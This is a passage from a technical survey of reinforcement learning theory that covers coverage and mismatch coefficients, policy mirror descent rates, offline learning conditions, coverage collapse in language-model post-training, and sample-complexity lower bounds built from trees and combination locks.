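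The second row uses a softmax policy, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of a parameter. The slope then contains an extra factor π(a | s), so it also vanishes as the probability of a good action approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the uncorrected method eventually converges if μ covers every state, but they don't prove a rate for it. They obtain a rate by adding a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as any action probability approaches zero. Where the gradient of the penalised objective is small enough, every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least 1/(2|A|).

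### How the natural gradient avoids the coefficient

The natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's actions in the states it visits. With a separate softmax parameter for every state and action, both the gradient and the matrix contain the factor d(π, D)(s), and the two cancel. What remains is the update

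π_{t+1}(a | s) = π_t(a | s) · exp(β A_t(s, a))/Z_t(s),

where β is the step size, A_t is the advantage over the current policy π_t, and Z_t(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The learner trains and is judged on D, and it begins with the uniform policy. Agarwal and colleagues' proof, in normalised values with R = 1, has five steps.

1. The average of A_t over π_t's own actions is zero, and the exponential function is convex, so log Z_t(s) is never negative.
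2. By the performance difference lemma, the improvement from any start distribution q is at least 1/((1 − γ)β) times the average of log Z_t over d(π_{t+1}, q). Since d(π_{t+1}, q) ≥ (1 − γ)q, it is also at least 1/β times the average over q.
3. The same lemma expresses the gap V^π⋆(D) − V_t(D) as 1/((1 − γ)β) times an average over d(π⋆, D). The quantity averaged is log Z_t plus the reduction, in that round, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π⋆ from the learner's policy. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.
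4. Setting q = d(π⋆, D) in step 2 shows that the average of log Z_t in step 3 is at most β[V_{t+1}(q) − V_t(q)].
5. Over T rounds, the reductions in divergence add up to at most log |A|, and the improvements from q add up to at most 1. The value never falls, so the final gap is at most the average gap.

The result is

V^π⋆(D) − V_T(D) ≤ (log |A|/β + 1)/((1 − γ)T),

which is at most 2/((1 − γ)T) if β is at least log |A|.

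Step 4 removes the coefficient by using d(π⋆, D) itself as a start distribution, whereas the transfer theorem has to compare d(π⋆, D) with the training distribution. The learner never needs to sample from d(π⋆, D), because its update in each state is the same for every start distribution.

This rate assumes that the learner knows the exact advantages in every state, including those it almost never visits. Exact policy iteration makes the same assumption, and its rate has no coefficient either. As β grows, the natural gradient update approaches the greedy one. On Kakade and Langford's chain, the number of updates may be small, but a learner that starts at the left-hand end and acts at random still needs about 10¹⁵ steps to collect its first sample with any reward.

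### Policy mirror descent and linear convergence

Policy mirror descent generalises this update. In every state it chooses the action probabilities that maximise β times the average of Q_t, minus a measure of distance from the current policy. It is the natural policy gradient when the distance is KL divergence. Xiao extends the bound of 2/((1 − γ)τ) iterations to a broad family of distances, and gets a much faster rate by letting the step size grow geometrically, for example by a factor of 1/γ per iteration.

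The ratio reappears in the faster rate. Suppose that training and judging both use μ, and that the step is so large that the new policy is practically greedy. In every state its actions then have at least as large an average advantage over π_t as the optimal policy's actions. Averaged over d(π⋆, μ), this advantage is at least (1 − γ) times the current gap. The actual improvement depends on the average over d(π_{t+1}, μ), and changing from one average to the other costs at most a factor

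ϑ = ‖d(π⋆, μ)/d(π_{t+1}, μ)‖∞ ≤ C_μ/(1 − γ),

where C_μ = ‖d(π⋆, μ)/μ‖∞. Each round therefore removes at least a fraction 1/ϑ of the gap. For finite steps there is an extra term, which fades as the steps grow. Xiao's bound on the number of rounds is

C_μ/(1 − γ) · log(2/τ).

Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence because the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Moving the guarantee to D multiplies the gap by at most ‖D/μ‖∞, so the bound on the number of rounds depends on this ratio only through its logarithm. On the ten-state chain with uniform restarts, C_μ is 6.5 and ‖D/μ‖∞ is 10. For a gap of 0.1 under D, the bound is 345 rounds, compared with 200 for a constant step. For a gap of 0.001, it is 645 rounds compared with 20,000, so the ratio is worth accepting when the learner needs high accuracy.

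### The ratio returns with estimated values

Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a version of the natural gradient that fits Q^π with a linear function of given features. The policy is a softmax of the same features. Training episodes start from μ with a uniformly random first action, and then follow the current policy. After many iterations the bound on the gap under D approaches

√(4|A|κ ε_stat/(1 − γ)³) + √(4|A|C ε_approx/(1 − γ)³).

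Both errors are mean squared errors. The statistical error ε_stat is how much the fitted function's error exceeds that of the best linear function, and it shrinks with more samples. The approximation error ε_approx is the error of the best linear function, so more samples do not reduce it. The coefficient C multiplies only the approximation error.

The statistical error has a milder factor, κ. This is the largest ratio, over all linear functions of the features, between a function's mean square in the states π⋆ visits and its mean square under the training start distribution, with uniformly random actions in both. If the only feature equals 1 everywhere, κ is 1 even when training covers a single state, because samples from that state are enough to estimate the one constant. But the learner cannot tell from those samples how far the constant is from the true values elsewhere, and bounding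 that error requires a finite C. With a suitable training start distribution, κ can be bounded by a polynomial in the number of features, regardless of the number of states.

For the ten-state chain, where C is 3.87, a bound of 0.1 requires a root-mean-square approximation error below about 0.0006. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the worst case by measuring the error of the best fit directly in the states π⋆ visits. This removes C from the bound, and the guarantee can be much better if the fitted function generalises well to those states. The learner usually cannot check whether it does, because it cannot sample those states.

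In mirror descent with growing steps, the gap falls at the same linear rate when Q_t contains errors, until it reaches an error floor. The errors do not accumulate. If the learner estimates Q_t by simulating from every state and action, Xiao's bound on the number of samples is proportional to |S||A|C_μ³/((1 − γ)⁶τ²), ignoring logarithms. One factor of C_μ comes from the number of rounds. The other two arise because the floor is proportional to C_μ times the error in Q_t, so the error must be C_μ times smaller, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error. Conservative policy iteration needed a number of restarts proportional to C⁴/τ⁴ for its estimates.

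### What replaces the discount factor

Gradient domination, step 2 of the natural gradient proof and the linear rate all use the inequality d(π, μ) ≥ (1 − γ)μ. Without discounting, this lower bound is zero, so something else must ensure that d(π, μ) gives weight to the restart states.

With a finite horizon H, the learner can draw a starting step h uniformly from 1 to H, draw a state from a restart distribution μ_h, and follow its policy to the end of the episode. Starting every training episode at step 1 is not enough, since the policy may have left the restart states by step 2. With random starting steps, the probability of being in state s at step h is at least μ_h(s)/H. The factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes H, and the coefficient becomes the largest ratio of d_h(π⋆, D)(s) to μ_h(s) over all steps and states.

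For undiscounted total reward in a process that eventually ends, expected visit counts replace probabilities. Starting from μ, the learner visits state s at least μ(s) times on average, because the start counts as a visit. This inequality has no horizon factor, but the coefficient is now the maximum over states s of π⋆'s expected number of visits to s divided by μ(s). If π⋆ takes 50 steps to finish, its expected visits sum to 50 while μ sums to 1, so the coefficient is at least 50 for any μ.

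In this setting, the value can also be discontinuous in the policy. Suppose the learner receives a reward of 1 on reaching the end of a chain and nothing before that. A policy that never moves has value 0, but one that moves with any positive probability eventually reaches the end and has value 1. The value therefore has no gradient at the policy that never moves. Policies that give every action a positive probability avoid this problem. They all allow the same transitions, so the states that the learner must eventually leave for good are the same under each of them, and the expected number of visits to those states is finite.

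With average reward, the long-run distribution does not depend on μ. In *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, Arda and Eryilmaz therefore assume that every policy can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Every state then has a long-run probability above some positive minimum under all policies. They compare the long-run distributions directly, using χ_t, the largest ratio over states of the long-run probability under the optimal policy to that under π_t. If χ_t never exceeds χ̄, mirror descent with growing steps multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/χ̄ each round, apart from a constant. If the estimated action values are off by at most ε_Q, the gap that remains is at most 2(χ̄ + 1)ε_Q.

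χ̄ can be huge. In Kakade and Langford's two-state example, the ratio exceeds five million for any comparison policy that spends more than half its time in j. The dependence on χ̄ is also unavoidable in the worst case: for any χ̄ above 1 and any number of rounds, there is a process and a first policy for which the gap falls at most about this fast, whatever the step sizes.

Typical behaviour may be much better. As the policy approaches a unique optimal one, χ_t approaches 1 and convergence speeds up. Arda and Eryilmaz ran 80 trials on each of four kinds of problem: random processes, a queue, a small grid and a car-rental problem. The median ratio of χ_t to χ̄ fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 within roughly 20 to 40 rounds and then stayed low. The problems are small, but the results suggest that the worst ratio mostly affects the first few dozen rounds.

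### Coverage in language-model post-training

A gradient method can lose coverage of good actions even when the distribution of states never changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study this for language-model post-training, which uses rewards to improve a base model already trained on large amounts of text. They treat each prompt x as a state and the complete response y as a single action, after which the episode ends. Prompts come from the same distribution in training and testing, so any mismatch is in the responses.

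They measure the response coverage of a policy π by

C_π = E_x[ 1/π(best responses | x) ],

the average over prompts of the expected number of attempts needed to produce a best response. Smaller values are better. For a given prompt, 1/π(best responses | x) is also the smallest maximum ratio to π that any optimal policy can have, so C_π is the counterpart of the mismatch coefficient for actions.

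The simplest method, REINFORCE, follows the gradient of the expected reward. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and a base model whose C_π is at most 6. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE first lowers the probability of the best response until C_π is exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the target gap, while the expected reward keeps rising. It then needs at least a comparable number of steps to recover. Drawing a handful of responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward would soon produce the best response.

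A small example shows how this coverage collapse can begin. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0.98 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The gradient for each response's softmax parameter is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, 0.886. It is 0.023 for the best response but 0.066 for the second-best, because the second-best is more common. After one step of size 0.2, the expected reward has risen to 0.8885, but the probability of the best response has fallen to 0.1992. The two-state example fails for a similar reason, since progress on a common option leaves a better one with too few visits.

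Many post-training methods penalize KL divergence from the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that this penalty does not prevent the collapse in coverage. To come within ε of the optimum, the learner has to give the penalty a weight of order ε, which is too weak to restrain the policy until after coverage has collapsed.

Their remedy is to keep a strong penalty but to reset its reference to the current policy at regular intervals. Such a reset changes only the policy that the penalty refers to, and doesn't move the learner to new states as a restart distribution would. If the learner solves each penalised problem exactly, the update is

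π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)),

where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. This is the natural policy gradient again, since in a one-step problem the advantage is the reward minus its average. The gap after T resets is at most log C_base/(ηT), where C_base is the base model's response coverage, and the probability of a best response never falls.

The coefficient again matters more when the solutions are approximate. The KL divergence between each new policy and its target must be at most 1/(64 C_base T² log(eT)). The gap is then at most log(2C_base)/(ηT), and for most prompts (at least 79 per cent when T = 100) the probability of a best response stays at least half its value under the base model.

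Huang and colleagues bound the total number of gradient steps for simplified versions of several existing methods, assuming a softmax policy over fixed features and a reward that is linear in the same features. A version of PPO without clipping needs a number of steps proportional to C_base/ε³, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the scale of the features and rewards. The strong penalty keeps the ratio of the target policy to the current one below e⁴, about 55, so the gradient cannot vanish while the current policy is still far from the target. A simplified version of the method used to train the Kimi models needs C_base^(5/4)/ε^(7/2) steps, because it subtracts the average reward as a baseline, which biases each update and requires a stronger penalty.

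Their experiment uses exact gradients to compare REINFORCE with the PPO version, which has a reset every 100 steps, on a modified form of the constructed problem. REINFORCE's reward plateaus for a long time, while the PPO version converges sooner and its coverage keeps improving. This confirms the mechanism on a problem chosen to exhibit it, but does not show how often coverage collapses in real language models. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, two training procedures for reasoning models, also reset the reference periodically. ProRL does so because the penalty towards a fixed reference had come to dominate the training objective and slow the updates.

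The guarantee requires the learner to solve each penalised problem accurately before the next reset, but developers often take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses. The guarantee also does not yet cover tasks in which a model acts over many rounds, where the states it reaches would again depend on its policy.

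## How coverage conditions differ, and what they cost with a fixed dataset

Conservative policy iteration needs training data that cover the optimal policy, while greedy iteration needs data that cover many other policies as well. In finite-horizon results, there are finer distinctions among coverage conditions. These matter most when the dataset is fixed, because the learner cannot collect more data where coverage is poor.

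### Six conditions

In a problem with H steps, training uses a separate distribution μ_h for each step h, with μ₁ = D. Let Π be the class of policies the learner chooses from.

- Comparator coverage is the largest ratio d_h(π′, D)(s)/μ_h(s) over all steps and states, for a single policy π′. If π′ is optimal, this is the finite-horizon mismatch coefficient.
- Class coverage is the largest comparator coverage of any policy in Π.
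- All-policy coverage is the largest comparator coverage of any policy at all, inside Π or outside it.
- Pushforward concentrability is the largest ratio P(s′ | s, a)/μ_{h+1}(s′) over all steps, states, actions and next states.
- Coverability is the smallest class coverage that any choice of μ could achieve.
- Spanning capacity is the largest coverability that Π has in any environment with the same states, actions and horizon.

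Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, orders three of them:

class coverage ≤ all-policy coverage ≤ pushforward concentrability.

Class coverage cannot exceed all-policy coverage, which takes the maximum over more policies. To compare all-policy coverage with pushforward concentrability, let C be the pushforward coefficient. A policy π can be in state s′ at step h + 1 only if it arrives there from some state and action at step h, so

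d_{h+1}(π, D)(s′) = Σ_{s,a} d_h(π, D)(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C μ_{h+1}(s′).

The inequality replaces each transition probability with its upper bound C μ_{h+1}(s′), and the remaining weights sum to one. At step 1 the ratio is 1, and C is at least 1.

Class coverage can be finite when all-policy coverage is infinite. Suppose the learner starts at the root of a binary tree and goes left or right at every step, each time to a new state. Let Π contain only the policy "always left", and let μ put all its weight on that policy's path. Class coverage is then 1. A policy that begins by going right reaches a state that has probability zero under μ, so all-policy coverage is infinite.

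All-policy coverage and pushforward concentrability differ for the same reason as in the earlier example of policies that permute N states. Suppose the horizon is finite, the learner starts in one of N equally likely states, each state has a single action that leads to its own successor, and μ₂ is uniform over the successors. Then all-policy coverage is 1 and pushforward concentrability is N.

| Condition | Depends on μ | Depends on the environment | Depends on the policy class | Tree | N successors |
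|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator coverage | yes | yes | only on the comparator | 1 | 1 |
| Class coverage | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| All-policy coverage | yes | yes | no | infinite | 1 |
| Pushforward concentrability | yes | yes | no | infinite | N |
| Coverability | no | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Spanning capacity | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |

Pushforward concentrability depends on transitions out of every state, including states that no policy can reach from D. If one of these unreachable states can transition to a state that has zero probability under μ, the coefficient is infinite, while all-policy coverage is unaffected. A learner with restarts cannot always ignore the unreachable states, because a restart drawn from μ may begin in one.

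### Computing coverability and spanning capacity

The definition of coverability involves a search over all possible distributions μ, but Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it to a sum. For each step, take the highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches each state, and add these probabilities up. Coverability is the largest such total:

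coverability = max over h of Σ_s max over π in Π of d_h(π, D)(s).

To see why, suppose some μ has class coverage C. Then d_h(π, D)(s) ≤ C μ_h(s) for every policy π, so the maximum of d_h(π, D)(s) over policies is also at most C μ_h(s). Since μ_h sums to 1, these maximum probabilities sum to at most C. Conversely, if μ_h is proportional to the maximum probabilities, the ratio d_h(π, D)(s)/μ_h(s) is at most their sum for every policy and state.

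The tree has 2^(h−1) states at step h, each of which some policy reaches with certainty. If Π contains all policies, coverability is therefore 2^(H−1), or 524,288 for 20 steps. If Π contains only "always left" and "always right", coverability is 2, because the two policies share the root and then each visit one state per step. In general, coverability is at most the number of policies in Π, and also at most the largest number of states at any one step.

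Some definitions use state-action pairs instead of states, which can raise the coefficient by a factor of at most |A|, the number of actions. For all policies in the tree, this doubles coverability to 2^H.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, introduced spanning capacity in this second form. They define it as the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at one step of any deterministic environment. They then prove that no environment with random transitions gives Π a larger coverability than the worst deterministic one. Spanning capacity never exceeds |A|^H, |Π|, or the number of state-action pairs.

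The spanning capacity can be much smaller than all three. Suppose each step has K states and two actions, 0 and 1, and each policy takes action 1 in one special state and action 0 everywhere else. There are HK such policies, and K can be as large as we like. In a deterministic environment, each policy follows the path of "always 0" until it reaches its special state, if it ever does. That path has only H states at which a policy can leave it, so the spanning capacity is H + 1. If each policy may have up to ℓ special states, the spanning capacity grows as H^ℓ.

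Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that spanning capacity is exponentially large for other classes, such as linear policies. The coverability of the same class may still be small in a particular environment, because spanning capacity is a worst case over environments.

### What the policy or value class must contain

Good coverage limits how much an error can grow when the state distribution changes, but it does not ensure that the learner can represent a good policy. Realizability means that Π contains an optimal policy. Policy completeness again means that Π contains a greedy improvement of each of its members, here at every step h.

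Adding a policy to a class can destroy completeness but not realizability. Suppose the learner first chooses between a safe action worth 0.5 and a risky one that leads to a state where a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0. A class that contains only "risky, then good" is complete, because that policy is its own greedy improvement. Now add "risky, then bad". If the learner follows this new policy after the first action, the safe action is worth 0.5 and the risky one 0, so the greedy improvement starts with the safe action. Neither policy in the class does, so the class is no longer complete, although it still contains the optimal policy.

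If the learner may combine different policies at different steps, completeness implies realizability, because the class contains the best actions for step H, the best actions for step H − 1 given those, and so on back to step 1.

Methods that learn value functions use a class F of candidate functions f(s, a) and have corresponding conditions. Value-function realizability means that F contains the optimal state-action value function Q⋆. Completeness now refers to the Bellman update T, which computes the value of acting once and then receiving the best value that f predicts:

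(Tf)(s, a) = (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ].

F is complete if it contains Tf for every f in F. For a finite class, completeness again implies realizability, as Chen and Jiang (2019) point out in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Applying T multiplies the largest distance to Q⋆ by at most γ, so repeated applications produce a new function each time until they reach Q⋆. Completeness keeps all these functions in F, which is finite, so F must contain Q⋆.

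Value-function realizability is a stronger assumption than policy realizability. Given a class that contains Q⋆, the learner can build a policy class that contains π⋆ by taking the greedy policy for each function. The reverse is not generally possible, since a simple policy can have a very complicated value function.

### Why Block MDPs have good training distributions

In a Block MDP, the environment has a small number of hidden states. At each step, the learner sees one of the very many observations that the current hidden state can produce, and no two hidden states can produce the same observation. The current hidden state and the action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next hidden state. For example, if a robot moves on a 10 × 10 grid but sees only camera images, there are 100 hidden states, one for each cell, and possibly billions of observations.

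A μ with good coverage exists however many observations there are. Suppose μ is the distribution obtained by drawing one of the S hidden states, z, uniformly and then drawing an observation x with probability q(x | z). Then μ(x) = q(x | z)/S. A policy that is in z with probability p sees x with probability p · q(x | z), so the ratio of this probability to μ(x) is pS, which is at most S. The same calculation bounds pushforward concentrability by S, since no transition leads to z with probability above 1.

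If the data must also cover actions, choosing them uniformly multiplies the bound by the number of actions, |A|. For a robot with four actions, this raises the bound on the coefficient from 100 to 400.

A uniform distribution over images would not guarantee a small ratio. If the goal cell has one image and the other cells have a billion between them, a policy that is certain to be at the goal has a ratio of about a billion.

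Chen and Jiang prove the bound S|A| for a μ that mixes distributions that policies actually produce. Each policy's probabilities of being in the S hidden states at some step form a row of S numbers, so at most S of these rows are linearly independent. They choose a largest possible set of linearly independent rows, picking the one that spans the most volume. Every other row is then a weighted sum of the chosen rows, with weights between −1 and 1, because swapping in a row with a larger weight would increase the volume. The average of the chosen rows therefore gives each hidden state at least 1/S of the probability that any policy gives it.

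This mixture may leave out hidden states that no policy reaches, so it bounds all-policy coverage but not necessarily pushforward concentrability. Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, bound pushforward concentrability for a broader family of environments, in which every transition distribution is a mixture of the same d distributions. The average of those d distributions has pushforward concentrability of at most d.

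Coverability also stays small if the images contain moving backgrounds that the robot cannot affect. Suppose the background has 1,000 possible frames, giving 100,000 combinations of cell and frame. A policy can react to the frame but cannot make any frame more likely. The probability of being in a given cell with a given frame is therefore at most the frame's probability times the highest probability of reaching that cell. Summing over frames gives the same total as before, so Xie and colleagues conclude that coverability is still at most 400.

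In all these cases the learner may be unable to sample from the good μ, because it does not know which images belong to which cell.

### The cost for fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration learns a value function from a fixed dataset of n transitions (s, a, r, s′), with s and a drawn from μ. It starts from any function f₀ in F and repeatedly applies a regression step.

1. For each transition, the learner computes the target (1 − γ)r + γ · max over a′ of f_{k−1}(s′, a′).
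2. It chooses as f_k the function in F with the smallest mean squared error on these targets.

After enough rounds, it returns the greedy policy for the last function. Let C be all-policy coverage for state-action pairs, with the maximum taken over every number of steps. Chen and Jiang prove that if F is finite and complete, the policy is within ε of optimal in normalised values (with R = 1), with probability at least 1 − δ, for

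n = O( C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) ).

C enters linearly because the regression controls squared errors. For any function g and any state-action distribution ν that a policy can produce,

E_ν[g²] ≤ C · E_μ[g²].

The root-mean-square error therefore grows by a factor of at most √C, whereas an average error can grow by a factor of C.

With a complete class, the mean squared error of each regression falls as ln(|F|/δ)/n. The accumulation of errors over successive rounds contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and acting greedily on wrong values at every step contributes another. The final gap is proportional to √(C ln(|F|/δ)/n)/(1 − γ)², and solving for n gives the bound. By comparison, a policy-search method that controls only an average error has to make that error C times smaller, which takes C² times as many samples.

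For the robot, let C = 400, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose that F is a complete class of a billion functions. The logarithm is about 23.7, so

n ≈ 400 · 23.7/(0.01 · 0.0001) ≈ 9.5 billion,

before constants. The constants in Chen and Jiang's proof raise this to about 1.3 trillion transitions. Doubling C doubles the number, and squaring the size of F does not quite double it.

Completeness is the more delicate assumption here. If the best fit to some Tf has a root-mean-square error of b under μ, the bound contains an extra term 2√C · b/(1 − γ)², which more data cannot remove. For the robot this term is 4,000b, so b must be below 0.000025 to keep it under 0.1. The class of all functions that give every image of a cell the same values is exactly complete, but to use it the learner would have to know which images show the same cell.

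### Dropping completeness

Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability alone is not enough for efficient learning from a fixed dataset, even with good all-policy coverage. Xie and Jiang found a method for which realizability is enough if the data also meet the stronger pushforward condition.

Their method compares the candidate functions in pairs. For each pair, it groups together all state-action pairs on which both functions are nearly constant, then applies a Bellman update that assigns one value to each group. It measures how much the update changes each candidate. Q⋆ changes very little in any of its comparisons. A poor candidate may also change little when paired with another poor candidate, but it changes more when paired with Q⋆. The method returns the function whose largest change across its comparisons is smallest.

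The grouping may combine states in proportions that no real policy would produce. All-policy coverage does not limit where transitions from such a mixture lead. Pushforward concentrability does, because it bounds the ratio of the next state's probability to its probability under the data distribution, whatever the starting distribution.

The number of samples is proportional to C² ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), ignoring further logarithms, where C is now the pushforward coefficient divided by the smallest probability of any action. One factor of 1/ε² is usual for estimation, and the other comes from the number of groups. With the good μ for the robot, C is again 400, and the bound rises from 9.5 billion to about 4 × 10¹⁸. The method also has to compare every pair of functions, so it is practical only for small classes, such as when choosing among the outputs of several other algorithms.

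### Pessimism and coverage of one comparator

A recorded dataset rarely covers every policy. Fitted Q-iteration can then fail because the fitted function may be far too high for state-action pairs the data doesn't cover, and the greedy policy chooses the actions with the highest fitted values. Pessimistic methods instead evaluate each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to general function classes. For each policy π in Π, their method keeps every function in F that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation for π on the dataset. Let L(π) be the lowest value any of these functions predicts for π from the start distribution. The method returns the policy π̂ with the highest L(π).

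Suppose that the true value function of each policy is among the functions kept for it. Then L(π̂) is at most the true value of π̂. It is also at least L(π′) for any comparator π′ in Π, since the method chose the highest score. Therefore

V^π′(D) − V^π̂(D) ≤ V^π′(D) − L(π′).

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for π′ alone. It equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average Bellman error over the states and actions that π′ visits, so the data only has to cover those. The method may greatly underestimate the value of policies that the data does not cover, but this does not affect the comparison with π′.

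If C is now the comparator's coverage, including actions, the number of samples is proportional to

C ln(|F||Π|/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)²).

Suppose half of the robot's recorded data comes from a good policy π′ and the other half from unrelated behaviour. The coverage coefficient of π′ is at most 2. With a billion functions, a million policies and the same γ, ε and δ as before, about 750,000 transitions are enough, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is relative to π′, so π̂ may still be far from optimal if π′ is. It also holds simultaneously for every other comparator in Π, each with its own coefficient. If the data covers only part of what a comparator does, the bound gains a term that depends on how much the remaining functions disagree about the uncovered part.

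In return, the method requires more of F. Fitted Q-iteration needs F to be complete under only the Bellman update that always takes the best next action. Here F must contain a good approximation to the value function of every policy in Π and be nearly closed under each policy's Bellman update. Searching directly over all policies and functions is also too slow, so Xie and colleagues give a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee. In each round, a critic produces a pessimistic value function f_k for the current policy π_k. An actor then applies the natural policy gradient update separately in each state, using f_k in place of the advantages.

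### Actor updates with a separate policy network

This update works well in each state separately, so it works for whatever states the comparator visits. But it builds the policy directly from the critic's functions, whereas practical systems usually train a separate policy network whose parameters affect many states at once. In *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026) study separate policy networks, assuming that a suitable pessimistic critic is already available and asking how the actor should use it.

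They prove that the obvious extension, choosing the network parameters that maximise the policy mirror descent objective on average over the dataset, can fail even with an accurate critic, unlimited data and good coverage of the comparator. In their example, the comparator beats the learner's policy by at least ½ in every round after the first, as measured by the critic on the comparator's states. The difference f_k(s, π′) − f_k(s, π_k) changes sign between states, so a small average on the dataset does not guarantee a small average on the states that π′ visits, as in the two-state example with policies a and b.

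Their first remedy is to fit the critic's advantages by least squares, using the gradient of log π_k(a | s) as the features, and to move the policy parameters in the direction of the fitted coefficients. Squared errors cannot cancel, so the mean squared error under the comparator's distribution is at most C times that on the dataset. If the features can represent the advantages exactly, the regression has no noise and needs only as many samples as parameters, and the remaining error falls as 1/√K over K rounds. Otherwise, an error of about √(C ε_fit) remains, where ε_fit is the mean squared error of the best fit.

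Their other update directly minimises the average error under the worst reweighting of the dataset with weights between 0 and C. The true ratio between the comparator's distribution and the data is one of these reweightings, so the bound applies to the comparator. The remaining error is at most √(C ε_fit) and can be much smaller, but the learner needs a reasonably accurate value for C.

If all the data comes from the comparator, no reweighting is necessary, and this update becomes a form of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions. In a small experiment with such data, the update converged to the comparator, which was not optimal, while the least-squares update settled on a worse policy. The analysis covers policies with explicit action probabilities, such as softmax and Gaussian policies, but does not yet extend to deterministic policies or to diffusion models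 that generate actions.

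## Lower bounds when no good restart distribution exists or can be found

All the guarantees so far need a distribution with a small coverage coefficient. In some environments every distribution has a large coefficient, because the available policies lead to too many different states. In others a good distribution exists, but the learner cannot sample from it or work out what it is. Lower bounds make both obstacles precise by showing that any learner of a given kind must fail on at least one environment in some family unless it takes at least a certain number of samples.

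### A tree with one better leaf

Chen and Jiang prove that a learner may need exponentially many samples even when it chooses its own data distribution. Letting it choose excludes the trivial case in which it fails because its data leave out the important states.

Their environment is a complete tree of depth H = ⌊1/(1 − γ)⌋, in which each of the |A| actions leads to a different child. The learner knows the tree, and transitions are deterministic. Only the |A|^H leaves give rewards. Each gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, except one leaf that gives 1 with probability ½ + ε. The learner has to find that leaf. Discounting multiplies every leaf's reward by the same factor, about 0.37, so it does not hide the difference.

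The function classes are very favourable to the learner. F contains the optimal state-action value function for every possible position of the better leaf, so it is realizable. Chen and Jiang also analyse a variant of fitted Q-iteration with a second class G, where completeness means that G contains the Bellman update Tf of every f in F. They satisfy this by including in G the update of every function in F under every possible tree. Both classes are small on the logarithmic scale that matters for sample bounds, with ln|F| = H ln|A| and ln|G| at most twice that.

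Each sequence of H actions leads to its own leaf, so each episode is one toss of that leaf's coin. The learner therefore faces the standard statistical problem of finding the best of N = |A|^H slot machines, or "arms".

Finding the better leaf takes about N/ε² tosses, for the following reason. Suppose first that all N coins are fair and that the learner makes n tosses. Fewer than a third of the leaves can receive more than 3n/N tosses on average, and fewer than a third can be the learner's final choice with probability above 3/N, so at least one leaf exceeds neither limit. Now suppose that this leaf is the better one. Telling its coin from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. If n = N/(12ε²), the leaf gets at most 1/(4ε²) tosses on average, which can raise the probability that the learner chooses it by only about ½. Chen and Jiang use the general form of this bound, which is proportional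 to |A|^H ln(1/δ)/ε².

With two actions and γ = 0.98, the tree has 50 levels and 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ leaves, while ln|F| is only about 35. For ε = 0.1, a learner that ran 9 × 10¹⁵ episodes would still have only a roughly even chance of finding the better leaf.

Choosing the data distribution μ does not avoid the lower bound, because a learner that explores can imitate any such choice. It knows the transitions, which are deterministic, so it can reach any state that μ might include, collect the same sample there, and then run the same algorithm. The lower bound for exploring learners therefore also applies to every combination of a data distribution and a fixed-dataset algorithm.

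This is consistent with the upper bounds because the coverage coefficient is also exponential. As with the branching tree in an earlier section, no μ can cover all the leaves well, and all-policy coverage is at least |A|^H. The bound for fitted Q-iteration grows in proportion to this coefficient, so it also exceeds 10¹⁵ here. The tree shows that such a bound must include the coefficient, however good the function classes are.

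The mismatch coefficient, which concerns only the optimal policy, depends on how well μ covers the path to the better leaf. If μ followed that path, the coefficient would be 1, and the learner could work back along the path with a number of tosses polynomial in H and 1/ε. But the path is different for each position of the leaf, so for any μ the learner fixes in advance, the finite-horizon coefficient is at least |A|^H for some position.

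### A lock with almost invisible good states

The tree has exponential coverability, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that policy learning can be hard even when coverability is small, so that a good μ exists and the learner only has to find it. For every horizon H, they construct a class of 2^H policies and a family of environments with two actions. In every environment, coverability is 2 and the class is policy complete. Even with a generative model, any proper deterministic algorithm that returns a policy within 1/8 of optimal needs 2^Ω(H) samples in at least one of the environments.

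The result settles a question that Jia, Li and colleagues had left open, namely whether an algorithm could use fewer samples in an easier environment, with the number depending only on that environment's coverability. In the worst-case environment, as Li explains, the number of samples needed with a local simulator or a generative model depends on the spanning capacity of the policy class. The spanning capacity in this construction is 2^H, because in a tree each policy would reach a different leaf.

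The environments are combination locks. Each step has two hidden states, one good and one bad, and the learner starts in the good one. At each step, the correct one of two actions keeps the learner in the good state, and the other moves it permanently to the bad state. The learner receives a reward of 1 for taking the correct action in the good state at the last step, and no reward otherwise. Each policy in the class plays a fixed sequence of H actions regardless of what the learner observes. The sequence of correct actions has value 1, and all the others have value 0.

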